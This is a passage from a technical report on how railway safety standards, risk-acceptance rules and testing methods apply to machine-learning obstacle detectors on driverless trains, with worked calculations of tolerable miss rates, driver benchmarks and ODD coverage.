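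That gap helps a supplier little, because the network must still meet the standard's ordinary requirements for specification, design and verification, which cause most of the difficulty. EN 50128 also had a fault-correction entry. CENELEC closed the gap for railways in its successor, EN 50716, by widening the entry to all AI and machine learning.

IEC is revising the generic standard, and ISO/IEC reported in 2024 that the fault-correction entry was under review. According to the draft scope that BSI published for comment, the third edition would sort software into technology classes. It would cover class I by itself, and class II only together with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, the unfinished successor to TR 5469. The draft scope makes no such provision for class III. IEC lists this clarification of how the standard applies to AI among the significant changes.

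According to its catalogue record, the software part of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* reached the final-draft stage on 1 June 2026, and the next step was planned for 24 August. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*. If IEC publishes it before TS 22440 is ready, developers of class II software will have only part of the rules they need.

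Neither document will change Table A.3, because the railway committee maintains EN 50716 separately. A railway supplier could still cite both in the rationale for using an NR technique, and an assessor would probably find them more persuasive than a method invented for one project.

### Technology classes and the obstacle detector

The technology classes come from TR 5469, which combines them with the usage levels described earlier. An obstacle detector that triggers the brakes is at level A1, while a network that only warns the system of a dirty camera lens could be at A2.

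The classes rank technology by how far known methods can assure it. Developers can build and review class I technology under existing functional-safety standards. For class II, those standards are not sufficient, but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. For class III, the standards are not sufficient and developers cannot identify such methods.

ISO/IEC apply the classes to the elements of a component separately, so an obstacle detector has more than one:

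| Element of the detector | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Code libraries and executable code that run the network | I | Engineers can review and test them like other software |
| Software that translates the trained network into executable code | I | Existing methods apply, much as they do to a compiler |
| The trained network | II or III | Depends on whether additional methods can show the necessary risk reduction |

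The division resembles the one in Annex C.3.2. Neither document resolves how to assure the trained network, but ISO/IEC add a criterion for deciding whether it can be assured.

Because that criterion refers to the necessary risk reduction, a network's class depends on its job as well as its technology. Suppose the best available methods can show that a detector misses at most one person in 1,000 encounters. The detector is in class II if the railway can tolerate one miss in 100, but in class III if it can tolerate only one in 100,000. A supplier therefore has to do much of the safety argument before it knows a detector's class.

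ISO/IEC knew of no suitable set of methods for class III technology at levels A1 to C when they published the report. For class II, they call for an "appropriate set of requirements" at each of those levels. The scheme therefore does not show how much more evidence a braking detector needs than an AI tool for designing one, and it does not refer to SILs.

The report offers a procedure for working out the requirements. ISO/IEC divide an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, deriving knowledge from the data and from people, and processing new inputs. At each stage the developers choose desirable properties, find methods that address them, and set acceptance criteria. For the detector's data, one property might be that the images cover the whole ODD. The method could be to count the images for each combination of weather, light and distance, and the criterion a minimum count for each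 combination. An overall argument then has to connect these criteria to the risk the railway can accept.

This last step is the hardest. Having 500 images of people in snow may be a sensible criterion, but it does not imply any particular failure rate. The developers need a separate argument that enough images of the right kind lead to a low enough rate, and TR 5469 does not supply that argument. As a technical report, it describes methods and problems but sets no requirements that a supplier could claim to meet.

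### The successor, TS 22440

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to turn the report into requirements. A joint working group is writing it, with members from ISO/IEC's AI committee and IEC's functional safety committee. BSI's reason for the project is that existing generic safety standards do not cover AI comprehensively, which makes AI difficult for industries to adopt.

Part 1 will contain the requirements and cover properties, risk factors, processes, methods, techniques and architectures. Part 2 will give guidance on the same subjects, and part 3 will give examples. The requirements will apply to the same uses of AI as TR 5469, and to AI that verifies safety functions. Developers will have to use them with a functional-safety standard. According to BSI, the series will cover all types of AI, with details specific to machine learning, and will consider how security threats can affect safety.

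The German standards body opened its projects for parts 1 and 2 in February 2025. The comment period on ISO/IEC's committee draft of part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft is an early version that national bodies can still change substantially, and no later stage is on public record for any of the parts.

The wording of the requirements is not public either. Judging by the scope, a supplier of an obstacle detector would probably have to state the detector's usage level, identify the class of each element, and choose methods for each stage from data to output. It matters more whether part 1 will specify how much evidence a given SIL requires. If it does not, it will improve the structure of a railway rationale, but the assessor will still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

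### What railways could borrow from cars and aircraft

The car industry has a published document for this purpose, ISO/PAS 8800. It covers the whole life of an AI system in a road vehicle, including data, architecture, testing and the evidence for a safety argument, according to the abstract of ISO's *Road vehicles*. ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard. It has since begun work on a full standard, starting with general requirements in *Road Vehicles*.

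In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) tried out ISO/PAS 8800 on a network that estimates how much charge is left in a car's battery. A wrong estimate could lead to overcharging and, in extreme cases, runaway heating. They applied ISO/PAS 8800 to the trained model and the AI system around it, and kept the vehicle function as a whole, the conventional parts and any conventional pre-processing under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for cars. Railways could divide the work between EN 50716 and a new set of AI rules in the same way.

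Railways could also adopt ISO/PAS 8800's approach to requirements that an AI system cannot meet. Developers go back and change the design of the larger system, for example by restricting the operating conditions or adding a different kind of sensor. On a railway, the restriction might be a lower speed limit in fog. Railway safety cases already include conditions of use, where such a limit could be recorded.

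*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes a process in which developers outline the safety argument and the AI safety requirements before they manage the data and build the model. They derive the requirements from several sources, including a definition of the possible inputs, the safety analysis, and weaknesses discovered in operation. This order would help a detector project, because the safety argument determines which images the developers need to collect.

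A third useful idea is the functional insufficiency, a limit in performance or a gap in the specification that becomes dangerous under certain conditions. It comes from ISO 21448, which car makers use alongside the other two standards when a system has complex sensors such as cameras. For example, a detector may miss a person against low sun even though the camera works and the code is correct. Railway engineers can call this a systematic failure, but their methods for systematic failures are mainly designed to find mistakes in development. The automotive category draws attention to the conditions that trigger the failure, such as low sun.

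Other parts of the automotive approach do not transfer to railways. Car makers grade a hazard partly by how easily the driver or another person could avoid the harm. An unattended train has no driver, cannot steer, and needs a long distance to stop. The resulting grades also do not convert simply to railway SILs.

The battery example shows a second limit. Skoglund and colleagues could add a simple conventional monitor that used voltage and temperature to block the most dangerous estimates, but no equally simple measurement reveals that a detector has overlooked a person. Skoglund and colleagues also warn that a monitor must handle every way the AI can fail, or some of the safety requirements still apply to the AI.

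ANSI/UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous vehicles that drive without human supervision, so its starting point is closer to an unattended train. It requires a safety case and gives developers long lists of points to consider in it. Railways already write safety cases and could use these lists to check them for gaps. Developers can choose how to argue each point, and an assessor judges how thorough the case is. According to the standard's preface, conformance does not guarantee a safe vehicle. A railway would still need its own tolerable failure rate and a way to demonstrate it.

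The aviation draft ED-324/ARP6983, by the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE, covers the development process more closely. It separates the design of a trained model from its implementation on the aircraft, and requires developers to check that the implemented model behaves like the trained one. This check would catch the image-shrinking error described earlier. The draft concentrates on models that developers train before delivery and then freeze, which suits the obstacle detector. Aviation's assurance levels do not carry over to railways, because they depend on aviation's own failure classification and certification rules.

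### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, only indirectly determines what a rail obstacle detector needs. A learned component that acts as a safety component of a train can count as high-risk AI under the Act. However, most of the Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to products covered by a group of laws that includes the rail interoperability directive, (EU) 2016/797.

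Article 106 of the Act instead amends the directive to require the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts rail rules about AI safety components. These requirements cover risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The 2026 amendments postponed the Act's high-risk duties but kept this indirect arrangement for rail.

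For now, the detector therefore needs railway authorisation, including the EU's common risk-assessment procedure, but not a separate approval under the AI Act. A supplier would still be wise to keep the data records and logs that the Act describes, since later rail rules may require them. Human oversight will be harder to carry over into rail rules. On an unattended train, it could only mean supervision from a control centre, where an operator would seldom have time to notice that the detector had missed someone.

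### Should the NR rating stay?

The main reason for keeping the rating is that the four challenges CENELEC listed in 2023 still have no generally agreed solution. The Institution of Engineering and Technology recommends a precautionary approach where there is uncertainty and the consequences can be severe, as when a train could fail to brake for a person. The rating also does not rule out a good project. The supplier must explain the choice, and an assessor can accept one detector and refuse another.

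Changing the rating too early could weaken that control. If CENELEC added AI to an approved combination, assessors would have to accept it as a valid technique and could question only how the supplier had applied it. They would then need a definition of correct application, which Annex C.3.2 does not contain.

One argument for replacing the NR rating is that it is too broad. A small decision tree that people can read gets the same rating as a neural network with millions of parameters. The rating is also the same for SIL 1 and SIL 4 functions, although their tolerable failure rates differ by a factor of about 1,000. TR 5469 at least separates technologies that existing methods can assure from those that need additional methods.

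The rating also gives suppliers no guidance. Each project has to invent its own justification, and the supplier may learn only at the end, after paying for the data and the tests, that the assessor does not accept it. Two assessors could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the same detector. Suppliers also have an incentive to argue that the network has hardly any safety role, because at Basic integrity they need neither a rationale nor an assessor for the software. CENELEC limits this by requiring that the integrity level be decided and assessed for the system as a whole.

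Hand-written software is not necessarily safer either. CENELEC says that machine learning is valuable where developers cannot fully specify the requirements in conventional forms such as truth tables. Recognising people in camera images is one such task. Hand-written rules would avoid the NR rating but might miss more people.

The case for replacing NR is stronger in the long run, provided that the committee writes the additional measures first. It could then use a conditional rating that refers to a table of those measures, as it already does for testing and modelling. The committee should start with SIL 1 and SIL 2, because EN 50716 does not make traceability mandatory there. SIL 3 and SIL 4 could stay at NR until suppliers have shown that the measures work at the lower levels.

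## How safe must the component be?

To plan the evidence for an obstacle detector, a supplier needs to know how often the detector is allowed to miss someone. In the European Union, Implementing Regulation (EU) 402/2013 sets out the procedure for deciding this, as part of a common safety method for evaluating risks when a railway changes.

### Three ways to accept a risk

The full procedure applies only to significant changes. The proposer, usually a railway or a manufacturer, judges significance from the worst credible result of a failure, how new and complex the change is, and how easily the railway could monitor or reverse it. Small earlier changes also count if together they add up to a significant one. *Risk Analysis for Automatic Train Operation* (Braband, Kinas and colleagues, 2023) classes driverless running on Germany's federal railways as a significant change.

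The proposer then defines the system and records its hazards in a log. Unless a hazard's risk is broadly acceptable, the proposer has to justify it in one of three ways:

- It can apply a code of practice, such as a standard. The code must be relevant to the hazard and generally recognised in the railway sector, or the proposer must persuade the assessment body that it is suitable anyway. A hazard that the code covers needs no further analysis.
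- It can compare the new system with a reference system, which has similar functions and interfaces and has proved itself in use under similar conditions.
- It can estimate the risk explicitly, from the severity and frequency of the possible accidents.

The regulation appears to still be in force. *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (Foreste, Viacava and colleagues, 2025), a study of automated driving for Europe's Rail last revised in December 2025, uses the same three principles.

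Codes of practice are little help with a learned obstacle detector. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) found no generally accepted rules for safety-critical machine learning in railways or any other industry. Codes can still cover other parts of a driverless train, and Braband and colleagues recommend using them wherever possible to avoid repeating old analyses.

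Existing driverless trains are poor reference systems. Metros run in a protected environment, so only some of their safety objectives carry over. The mining company Rio Tinto runs unattended trains on open track, but *Analysing Railway Accidents* (Lahneche, Haag and colleagues, 2024) points out that these cross desert and do not need obstacle detection.

Deutsche Bahn had the same difficulty with a less demanding system, a robot that photographs the undersides of trains so that a trained model can look for defects. Walter and Hegemann (2024), in *Safety Considerations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Train Maintenance*, could apply EN 50716 to the conventional software but found no comprehensive rulebook for the model. The comparable scanners already in use could not serve as a reference either, because they only assisted inspectors and had not proved reliable enough to replace them,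 so the remaining option was explicit risk estimation.

### The driver as a reference system

The driver the detector replaces is another possible reference system. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) cites three points in the regulation's first annex that allow a simplified approval if a computer vision system has functions and interfaces similar to the driver's. But few measurements of how well drivers detect obstacles have been published.

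A related principle, GAME (from the French for "overall at least equivalent"), appears in EN 50126-2 and requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. In *Analysis of the Safety Level of Obstacle Detection in Autonomous Railway Vehicles*, Rosić, Stamenković and colleagues (2022) derive the same requirement from EU law. The Railway Safety Directive aims to preserve the existing level of safety, so they conclude that an obstacle detector must at least match the driver.

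Estimates of the driver's performance differ enormously. A common assumption is that a driver makes one error per 1,000 hours (10⁻³ per hour). Thomas and Conrad call this simplistic and say that it leads to comparatively strict targets for a detector. For example, if each error were a 30-second lapse of attention, the driver would be inattentive for only 1/120,000 of the time, and a detector would have to be almost perfect to match that. But the calculation assumes that an attentive driver always sees the obstacle early enough to stop.

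Lahneche and colleagues tested that assumption with accident records. Railways record collisions but seldom record the ones drivers avoid, so nobody knows how many obstacles there were in total. To estimate the total, the researchers assumed that drivers can never stop in time at night or in curves, so every obstacle in those conditions ends in a recorded accident. They also assumed obstacles are equally common in all conditions.

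Their data came from one European region and began in January 2022. Of 921 accidents, 611 had a usable location. Trains did 41.55% of their running in daylight on straight track, so if drivers made no difference, 41.55% of the accidents should have happened there. The actual share was 33.72%. The share of collisions that drivers avoid in good visibility is therefore:

1 − (33.72 / 41.55) ÷ (66.28 / 58.45) ≈ 28%

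The uncertainty from sampling gives a range of 16% to 40%. Across all conditions, drivers avoid about 12% of collisions.

These percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. People probably walk on or near the track more by day than by night. If obstacles were one and a half times as common in daylight on straight track as elsewhere, the same data would imply that drivers avoid 52% of collisions there. The researchers also counted track as curved if its radius was below 10 kilometres, although a bend near that limit may hide very little. If drivers avoid some collisions in those gentle bends, 28% is too low. The records also include wild animals, thrown stones and suicides, and a collision with someone who steps out at the last moment is little evidence of how well the driver was watching.

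Rosić and colleagues got a very different result when they surveyed 68 Serbian train drivers with an average of 21.7 years' experience. The drivers reported 53 collisions with people, including suicides, and about 255 near misses, so 83% of these events ended without a collision. The two results measure different things. Many people in near misses get off the track by themselves, perhaps after hearing the horn, whereas Lahneche and colleagues were interested in obstacles that require the train to stop.

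Under GAME, the 12% figure would be a very lenient target. A detector that prevented 20% of collisions in all conditions would be better than the driver overall but worse in daylight on straight track. It could also miss many people whom it had plenty of time to detect. Most of the collisions in the 12% calculation were unavoidable because the driver could not see far enough, and that does not justify accepting a detector that misses people in plain view.

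A fairer comparison would show the driver and the detector the same scenes and record when each detects the obstacle. Researchers have started to collect the necessary data. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* provides 711 measurements of drivers from controlled experiments. Cogan and Milius (2024), in *Train Driver Visual Performance*, found in a simulator that drivers' reaction times depend on the train's speed and on the object's size and contrast. Tagiew and Klotz (2024), in *Performance Metric for Horn and Brake Automation on Mainline Trains*, propose a measure, based on missed obstacles, that could be used for both drivers and machines. In 2025 a German working group was preparing DIN SPEC 91516, which covers how to use human driving performance to specify AI for automatic trains.

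Reaction times measure only part of a driver's skill. The Serbian drivers said they sound the horn without braking for a railway worker on the track, who is trained to get clear, but start braking a long way off for small children. A detector that braked for everything would be a poor substitute for that judgement. Rosić and colleagues warn that emergency braking can derail a train, and that an unnecessary stop takes much longer to deal with when no staff are on board.

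### What the explicit estimates found

Braband and colleagues made an explicit estimate for the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research. They listed the functions of a GoA3 or GoA4 train and considered how each could fail. For each failure, they chose an accident class from descriptions of typical events, which others had checked against Deutsche Bahn's accident database. The classes are based on a severe but credible accident rather than an average one. They then gave credit for barriers, meaning anything else that could prevent the accident, and read the safety requirement from a table called a risk score matrix.

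The method is only partly numerical because Germany lacks the data to estimate every quantity in a full calculation. As a check, the team separately estimated how reliably people perform in today's operation, up to GoA2, and compared the results. The requirements ranged from SIL 1 to SIL 3, depending on the function, with SIL 3 only in exceptional cases.

The German safe.trAIn project extended this work and arrived at a target of 1% probability of failure on demand. Thomas and Conrad report this target but don't give its derivation. It applies to each encounter and a SIL applies to each hour, so the two can't be compared directly, although 1% looks far weaker than even SIL 1.

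The estimates also depend on how much credit the analyst gives for barriers. Foreste and colleagues analysed functions that drive the train but do not look for obstacles. They gave credit for automatic train protection, which already prevents speeding, but still could not confirm the designers' assumption that Basic integrity was sufficient for the driving module. On an open line, nothing comparable protects a person on the track if the detector fails. The main barrier is that the track is usually empty, and analysts can disagree about how much credit to give for that.

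### From accidents to encounters

A worked example shows how a tolerable accident rate becomes a target for each encounter. The 68 Serbian drivers had about 1,476 years of experience between them. If they each drove for 1,200 hours a year, they met a person on or near the track about once every 5,700 hours of driving. That is 200 encounters per million train-hours, rounded up.

The detector does not affect the outcome of all of these. Suppose that in 80 of the 200 encounters the person gets clear without any help, and that in another 20 the person appears too late for the train to stop. The other 100 depend on the detector. Suppose also that every miss in those 100 encounters is fatal, and that the duty holder tolerates one such death per million train-hours. The detector may then fail in one of the 100 encounters, which gives a target of 1%. As a formula:

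target = tolerable fatal accidents per hour ÷ (encounters per hour × share that depend on the detector × chance that a miss is fatal)

= 10⁻⁶ ÷ (2 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.5 × 1) = 0.01

The division into 80, 20 and 100 and the tolerable death rate are invented, so this does not show that 1% is correct. It shows how the target changes with the inputs:

| Situation | Encounters per million hours that depend on the detector | Chance that a miss is fatal | Tolerable fatal accidents per million hours | Target per encounter |
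|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example line | 100 | 100% | 1 | 1% |
| Ten times as many people on the track | 1,000 | 100% | 1 | 0.1% |
| Slow line, where half of misses are fatal | 100 | 50% | 1 | 2% |
| Landslides that could derail a train | 1 | 100% | 0.01 | 1% |

A landslide could kill many passengers, so the duty holder in the last row tolerates such an accident only a hundredth as often. But landslides are also 100 times rarer than people on the track, so the target is the same as for the example line.

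Braking distance determines which encounters depend on the detector. Suppose a train slows by 0.7 metres per second every second, and the detector and brakes take two seconds to react. The train needs about 860 metres to stop from 120 km/h, but only 400 from 80 km/h. If a bend hides a person until the train is 600 metres away, the faster train cannot stop in time even with a perfect detector. A driver can see even less far at night, because headlights reach only 100 to 150 metres, according to Lahneche and colleagues. To stop within 150 metres, this train would have to run at less than 50 km/h.

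A lower speed limit can therefore make the detector's target stricter while making the railway safer. If it allowed the train to stop in 10 of the 20 hopeless encounters, 110 encounters would depend on the detector, and the detector's target would tighten from 1% to about 0.9%. Total deaths would fall from 21 to 11 per million hours. Improving the detector tenfold instead, to 0.1%, would reduce the total only from 21 to 20.1.

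Spending money on fences or lower speeds may save more lives than spending it on a slightly better detector, which is a good argument for a moderate target. The counter-argument is about responsibility, because the train could have avoided a person whom the detector overlooks. Rosić and colleagues note that in driverless operation, responsibility for accidents moves from the driver to those who design and approve the equipment.

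The example also shows how 1% can be consistent with SIL 1 to SIL 3. On the example line, a 1% detector fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the strict end of SIL 1. If only one encounter per million hours depended on it, the rate would be 10⁻⁸ per hour, the strict end of SIL 3. An analyst who ignored how often the track is empty would require a failure probability far below 1%. The published targets may therefore differ because analysts made different assumptions about encounters and barriers, rather than because they disagreed about how much risk is acceptable.

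Better data on how often trains encounter people would help to settle this. Thomas and Conrad expect that the targets could be much less strict if they properly reflected how often obstacles occur and how well drivers actually perform, provided the data are good enough and the authorities and the public accept them.

### From encounters to images

The target for an encounter applies to the whole detection function, including the camera and the rules that combine results. A network classifies single images, so its developers need a per-image target.

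*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives one for an aircraft system at NASA's Ames Research Center. While the aircraft is taxiing, a camera takes images and a neural network checks each image for a "no entry" sign. If it finds a sign, the system warns the pilots.

The derivation starts from the effect of a failure. Because the pilots also watch for signs, a failed warning counts as minor, and aviation guidance allows one minor failure per 1,000 flight hours. A fault tree, which shows how smaller failures combine to cause a larger one, divides this allowance between the parts of the system. After an adjustment for the average of two signs per flight, the learned component may miss a sign in one of every 5,000 taxi operations.

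The system has time to examine 12 images of a sign and confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If the network misses each image with probability *m*, independently of the others, the chance of failure is:

P(failure) = Σ C(12, *i*) *m*ⁱ (1 − *m*)¹²⁻ⁱ, for *i* from 7 to 12

C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The result reaches one in 5,000 when *m* is about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at 0.1. A network that misses one image in ten would miss about one sign in 20,000.

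On a train with a 1% target per encounter, the same six-out-of-12 rule would let the network miss about 23% of images. The 80–99% accuracy that Lefebvre Renard and colleagues considered far too low for a SIL might therefore be enough if the misses were independent. The developers would need a miss rate below 23%, because dirty lenses and other failures also count towards the 1%.

Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, but assumes independence only to set the requirements. Developers must still verify the finished component on realistic sequences of images. This verification is essential because, in the worst case, the network would recognise a person in all 12 images or in none, and missing 23% of images would mean missing 23% of people. A supplier should use the image target to guide development, but the detector must meet the encounter target.

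The confirmation rule also limits false alarms. A detector running at ten images a second processes 36,000 an hour. If it wrongly reported an obstacle in one image in 10,000, and the train braked each time, the train would stop unnecessarily three or four times an hour. Requiring six detections out of 12 removes isolated errors, but a bush that looks like a person in every image would still stop the train. Pai leaves false alarms to future work and admits that the present requirements are too optimistic because they don't account for them.

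### People the average leaves out

A detector can meet an average target and still miss the same kind of person every time. Suppose that 1% of the people on the track are lying down, and that the detector misses all of them but detects everyone else. Its failure rate is 1%, so it meets a 1% target. Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024) object in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* that purely statistical measures can overlook rare situations that a system always handles badly.

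They propose a method called SACRED, developed with a hypothetical driverless version of the Berlin S-Bahn in mind. It has seven steps:

1. Turn the idea for the system into a description of where and how it will operate.
2. Identify hazards, both in the physical surroundings and in how the computer represents them.
3. Check the hazards and find suitable responses, for example by interviewing drivers or reading incident reports.
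4. Rank the hazards by importance, and return to step 2 if new ones have come up.
5. Plan what happens when the system fails to detect or respond to an important hazard.
6. Compare the proposed design with available technology.
7. Define the limits within which the system can operate safely.

SACRED helps developers to identify groups such as people lying down before they set any targets, but it does not supply the targets.

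Past safety records will not reveal these groups either. For a later study, *Insights from Railway Professionals*, Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025) interviewed eight current and former railway workers and union staff. Drivers and route designers mostly judged safety by what had already happened. Those who had opened new lines said they followed guidelines from earlier routes, which the railway updates after incidents. A driver's accident record contains no information about what a new neural network will overlook.

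One way to deal with the problem is to set a target for each group and condition. Thomas and Conrad recommend dividing the ODD into many small parts, each with its own requirement and tests. A railway could require an average failure rate of at most 1% and a rate below 5% for every listed group, which would rule out the detector that misses everyone lying down. However, each group then needs enough test encounters of its own, and some groups are very rare.

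Drivers have weaknesses too, so a detector that works better for some people than for others could arguably still be an improvement. In Cogan and Milius's simulator, drivers reacted faster to larger and higher-contrast objects, which suggests that they would notice a child in dark clothes later than an adult in a bright jacket. GAME permits such differences as long as overall safety does not fall. But a driver who reacts late may still slow the train or sound the horn, whereas a network that never recognises a person lying down will trigger neither.

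A better way to use drivers as a benchmark would be to compare the detector with them separately for each group of people. If drivers detect a person lying down at 300 metres on average, the detector should average at least that distance, however well it detects people standing up. This would still not protect a group that nobody had thought to list, such as people carrying large umbrellas, so the supplier also has to look for unexpected failures in the trained network.

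## What replaces code-based verification for a trained network?

Engineers find mistakes in conventional software by tracing each requirement to the code that implements it, reading that code, and testing until every part of it has run. These methods do not work on a network's parameters. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) explains why in the case of aircraft software, and Thomas and Conrad applied its analysis to driverless trains.

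### Why the usual methods fail

Training adjusts all of a network's parameters together, so nobody can trace a requirement, such as detecting a person lying down, to specific parameters.

Testers of conventional software measure code coverage, the share of statements and branches that their tests execute, because unexecuted code may indicate a missing test or an unintended function. This measure fails for a trained network because almost every image passes through the same multiplications and additions. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single random input executed 100% of a network's code. One photograph of an empty track could therefore give a detector complete coverage, even if it had never detected a person.

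Reviewing a trained network's parameters fails because people cannot read them and judge whether they are accurate and consistent. Aviation has a rule for parameter files, such as configuration tables, but it requires developers to verify all the behaviour that the file produces, which is practical for a short table but impossible for a large network. Tests with suitable data can still meet some of the aims of a review.

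The four unsolved challenges that CENELEC lists in Annex C.3.3 of EN 50716 overlap with these three failures.

| Failure in conventional methods | Related challenge in Annex C.3.3 | Proposed substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability: no link from a requirement to parameters | Training data must be complete and accurate enough | Small sub-domains of the ODD, each with its own requirements, data and tests |
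| Coverage: almost any input runs all the code | Nobody knows what coverage the tests achieve | Coverage of operating conditions |
| Review: people cannot read the model | Static analysis is impossible, and it is hard to check that the network has learned the correct function | Tests on separate data; explanation methods |
| No direct counterpart | A small change to an image can completely change the answer, because the network relies on correlations and not on causes | Robustness tests; proofs of stability |

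### Dividing the ODD into small parts

Thomas and Conrad divide the ODD into small parts, which they call micro-ODDs, and use them as their main answer to the traceability problem. The idea comes from *Towards the Quantitative Verification of Deep Learning for Safe Perception* (2022), in which Schleiß, Hagiwara and colleagues divide a network's possible inputs in this way and assign more tests to the riskier parts.

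The developers need a structured description of the ODD before they can divide it. *Specification of Operational Design Domain in Rail* (DIN DKE SPEC 99004) provides a common list of headings for railway ODDs. *VeriODD* (2025) presents a tool that translates an ODD into logical formulas. A solver can then check whether the ODD's rules are consistent and whether a given set of conditions lies inside it. These checks apply to the description, not the network.

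For example, a person might be crouching at dusk on a curve with a radius of 500 metres, where the trees on the inside stand 15 metres from the track. A camera can see roughly √(8 × radius × clearance) along such a curve, which here is √(8 × 500 × 15), or about 245 metres. With the braking assumptions used earlier, a train at 60 km/h needs about 232 metres to stop. It covers the 13-metre difference in less than a second.

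The person is also small in the image. Someone crouching, 0.8 metres high and 240 metres away, takes up 0.19 degrees of the vertical view. A camera with 100 pixels per degree shows them 19 pixels high, compared with about 42 for a standing adult.

| Part of the micro-ODD | Content in this example |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Radius of 500 to 600 metres; trees at least 15 metres from the track; speed up to 60 km/h; natural light of 3 to 400 lux; dry weather; person crouching between the rails |
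| Requirement | Report the person at least 232 metres ahead; fail in at most 5% of encounters |
| Training data | Recordings of crouching people in these conditions, with varied clothing and backgrounds |
| Tests | Staged encounters on other curves, with other people |
| Records | The release trained on these data, its test results and any restrictions that follow |

An assessor can trace this requirement to a set of images and a test result, as the lenient reading of EN 50716 requires. If the detector fails the tests, the supplier also knows that a speed restriction might help. At 40 km/h the train needs only about 110 metres to stop, which leaves the detector about 12 seconds. By the end of that time, the person is as tall in the image as the standing adult was at 240 metres.

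Thomas and Conrad accept that micro-ODDs only partly solve the traceability problem. Tracing still stops at the training data, because nobody knows which parameters resulted from the images of crouching people.

Schäfer and Cichon tried the approach on a simulated shunting locomotive in a Munich freight yard (*Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, 2025). They restricted the operational design domain (ODD) to one movement between two tracks, in sunshine, between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. Cubes with edges of up to three metres represented every possible obstacle. Eight situations, each with seven cube sizes (counting no cube as one size), gave 56 tests.

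Serious faults appeared even in this tiny domain. The system lost cubes with edges of about two metres or more. It stopped for obstacles on a neighbouring track because its map described 1.5 kilometres of route with only 27 points and put the curves in the wrong place. It also drove past its destination when the track was clear because nobody had programmed it to stop there.

However, the detector in the trial was a conventional program that grouped laser measurements. A cube is a sensible substitute for a person if the detector only looks for solid objects in the train's path. A network trained on photographs responds to appearance as well as size, so its success with grey cubes would be poor evidence that it could detect a crouching person.

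Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, proposes to keep dividing until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each part. If the detector misses 2% of crouching people in light clothes and 30% of those in dark clothes, the example above needs splitting. Wiesbrock admits that developers can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources, because they do not know in advance which differences affect the network's failure rate.

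### What to count instead of code

EN 50716 already allows substitutes for code coverage when engineers design software as a model, such as a state diagram. CENELEC has them define new criteria that cover every part of the model as thoroughly. The closest equivalent for a network is neuron coverage, the share of its internal units that the tests activate. But *M3-Test* (2026) cites evidence that tests with higher neuron coverage do not reliably find more defects. Counting combinations of units is more thorough, though *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) warns that this can require heavy computation in large networks. Thomas and Conrad conclude that no measure of a network's structural coverage is generally accepted.

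Developers can count combinations of operating conditions instead. Suppose that an ODD has five attributes with four values each:

- **Light:** daylight, low sun, dusk, night
- **Weather:** clear, rain, fog, snow
- **Track:** straight, gentle curve, tight curve, junction
- **Posture:** standing, walking, crouching, lying
- **Surroundings:** field, woodland, cutting, platform

There are 4⁵, or 1,024, complete combinations. Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests by requiring only that every combination of two values, or of three, appears in the test set.

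| Combinations to cover | How many exist | Fewest tests that cover them all |
|---|---|---|
| Two values, such as dusk and crouching | 160 | 16 |
| Three values, such as dusk, crouching and tight curve | 640 | 64 |
| All five values | 1,024 | 1,024 |

Each test contains ten pairs of values, so 16 well-chosen tests can cover all 160 pairs. Those 16 tests cover only 160 of the 640 triples. A supplier could therefore report 100% pairwise coverage and still have only a one in four chance of having tested a particular triple, such as a crouching person at dusk on a tight curve.

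Walter and Hegemann recommend pairwise testing to reduce the effort, because case studies of software found that many failures involve only one or two characteristics. Those studies predate modern neural networks, and the finding may not carry over to camera images. Crouching makes a person look smaller, dusk reduces the contrast, and a curve in the track shortens the time available to detect them. A detector might work under any two of these conditions but fail under all three. Three-way coverage therefore seems a sensible minimum for attributes that affect how visible a person is.

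Real ODDs are much larger. Twenty attributes with four values each would have about a trillion complete combinations. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, developed a way to reduce the number at the German Aerospace Center:

1. Merge attributes that describe similar things, such as the type and intensity of rain.
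2. Work out which attributes depend on each other, through physical laws or statistically.
3. Remove combinations that are impossible or have no bearing on safety.
4. Divide the remaining ranges into intervals, with narrower ones where safety is more sensitive.
5. List the combinations that have no recorded case, create those cases, and repeat.

They applied this to a network that advises pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision. It removed about 60% of the combinations, and they kept any whose relevance was uncertain. But their method counts a combination as covered once it has a single recorded case. They acknowledge that such coverage is necessary for correct behaviour but does not guarantee it. For example, one success with a crouching person at dusk is only weak evidence that the network will succeed with the next one.

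### Data in the right proportions

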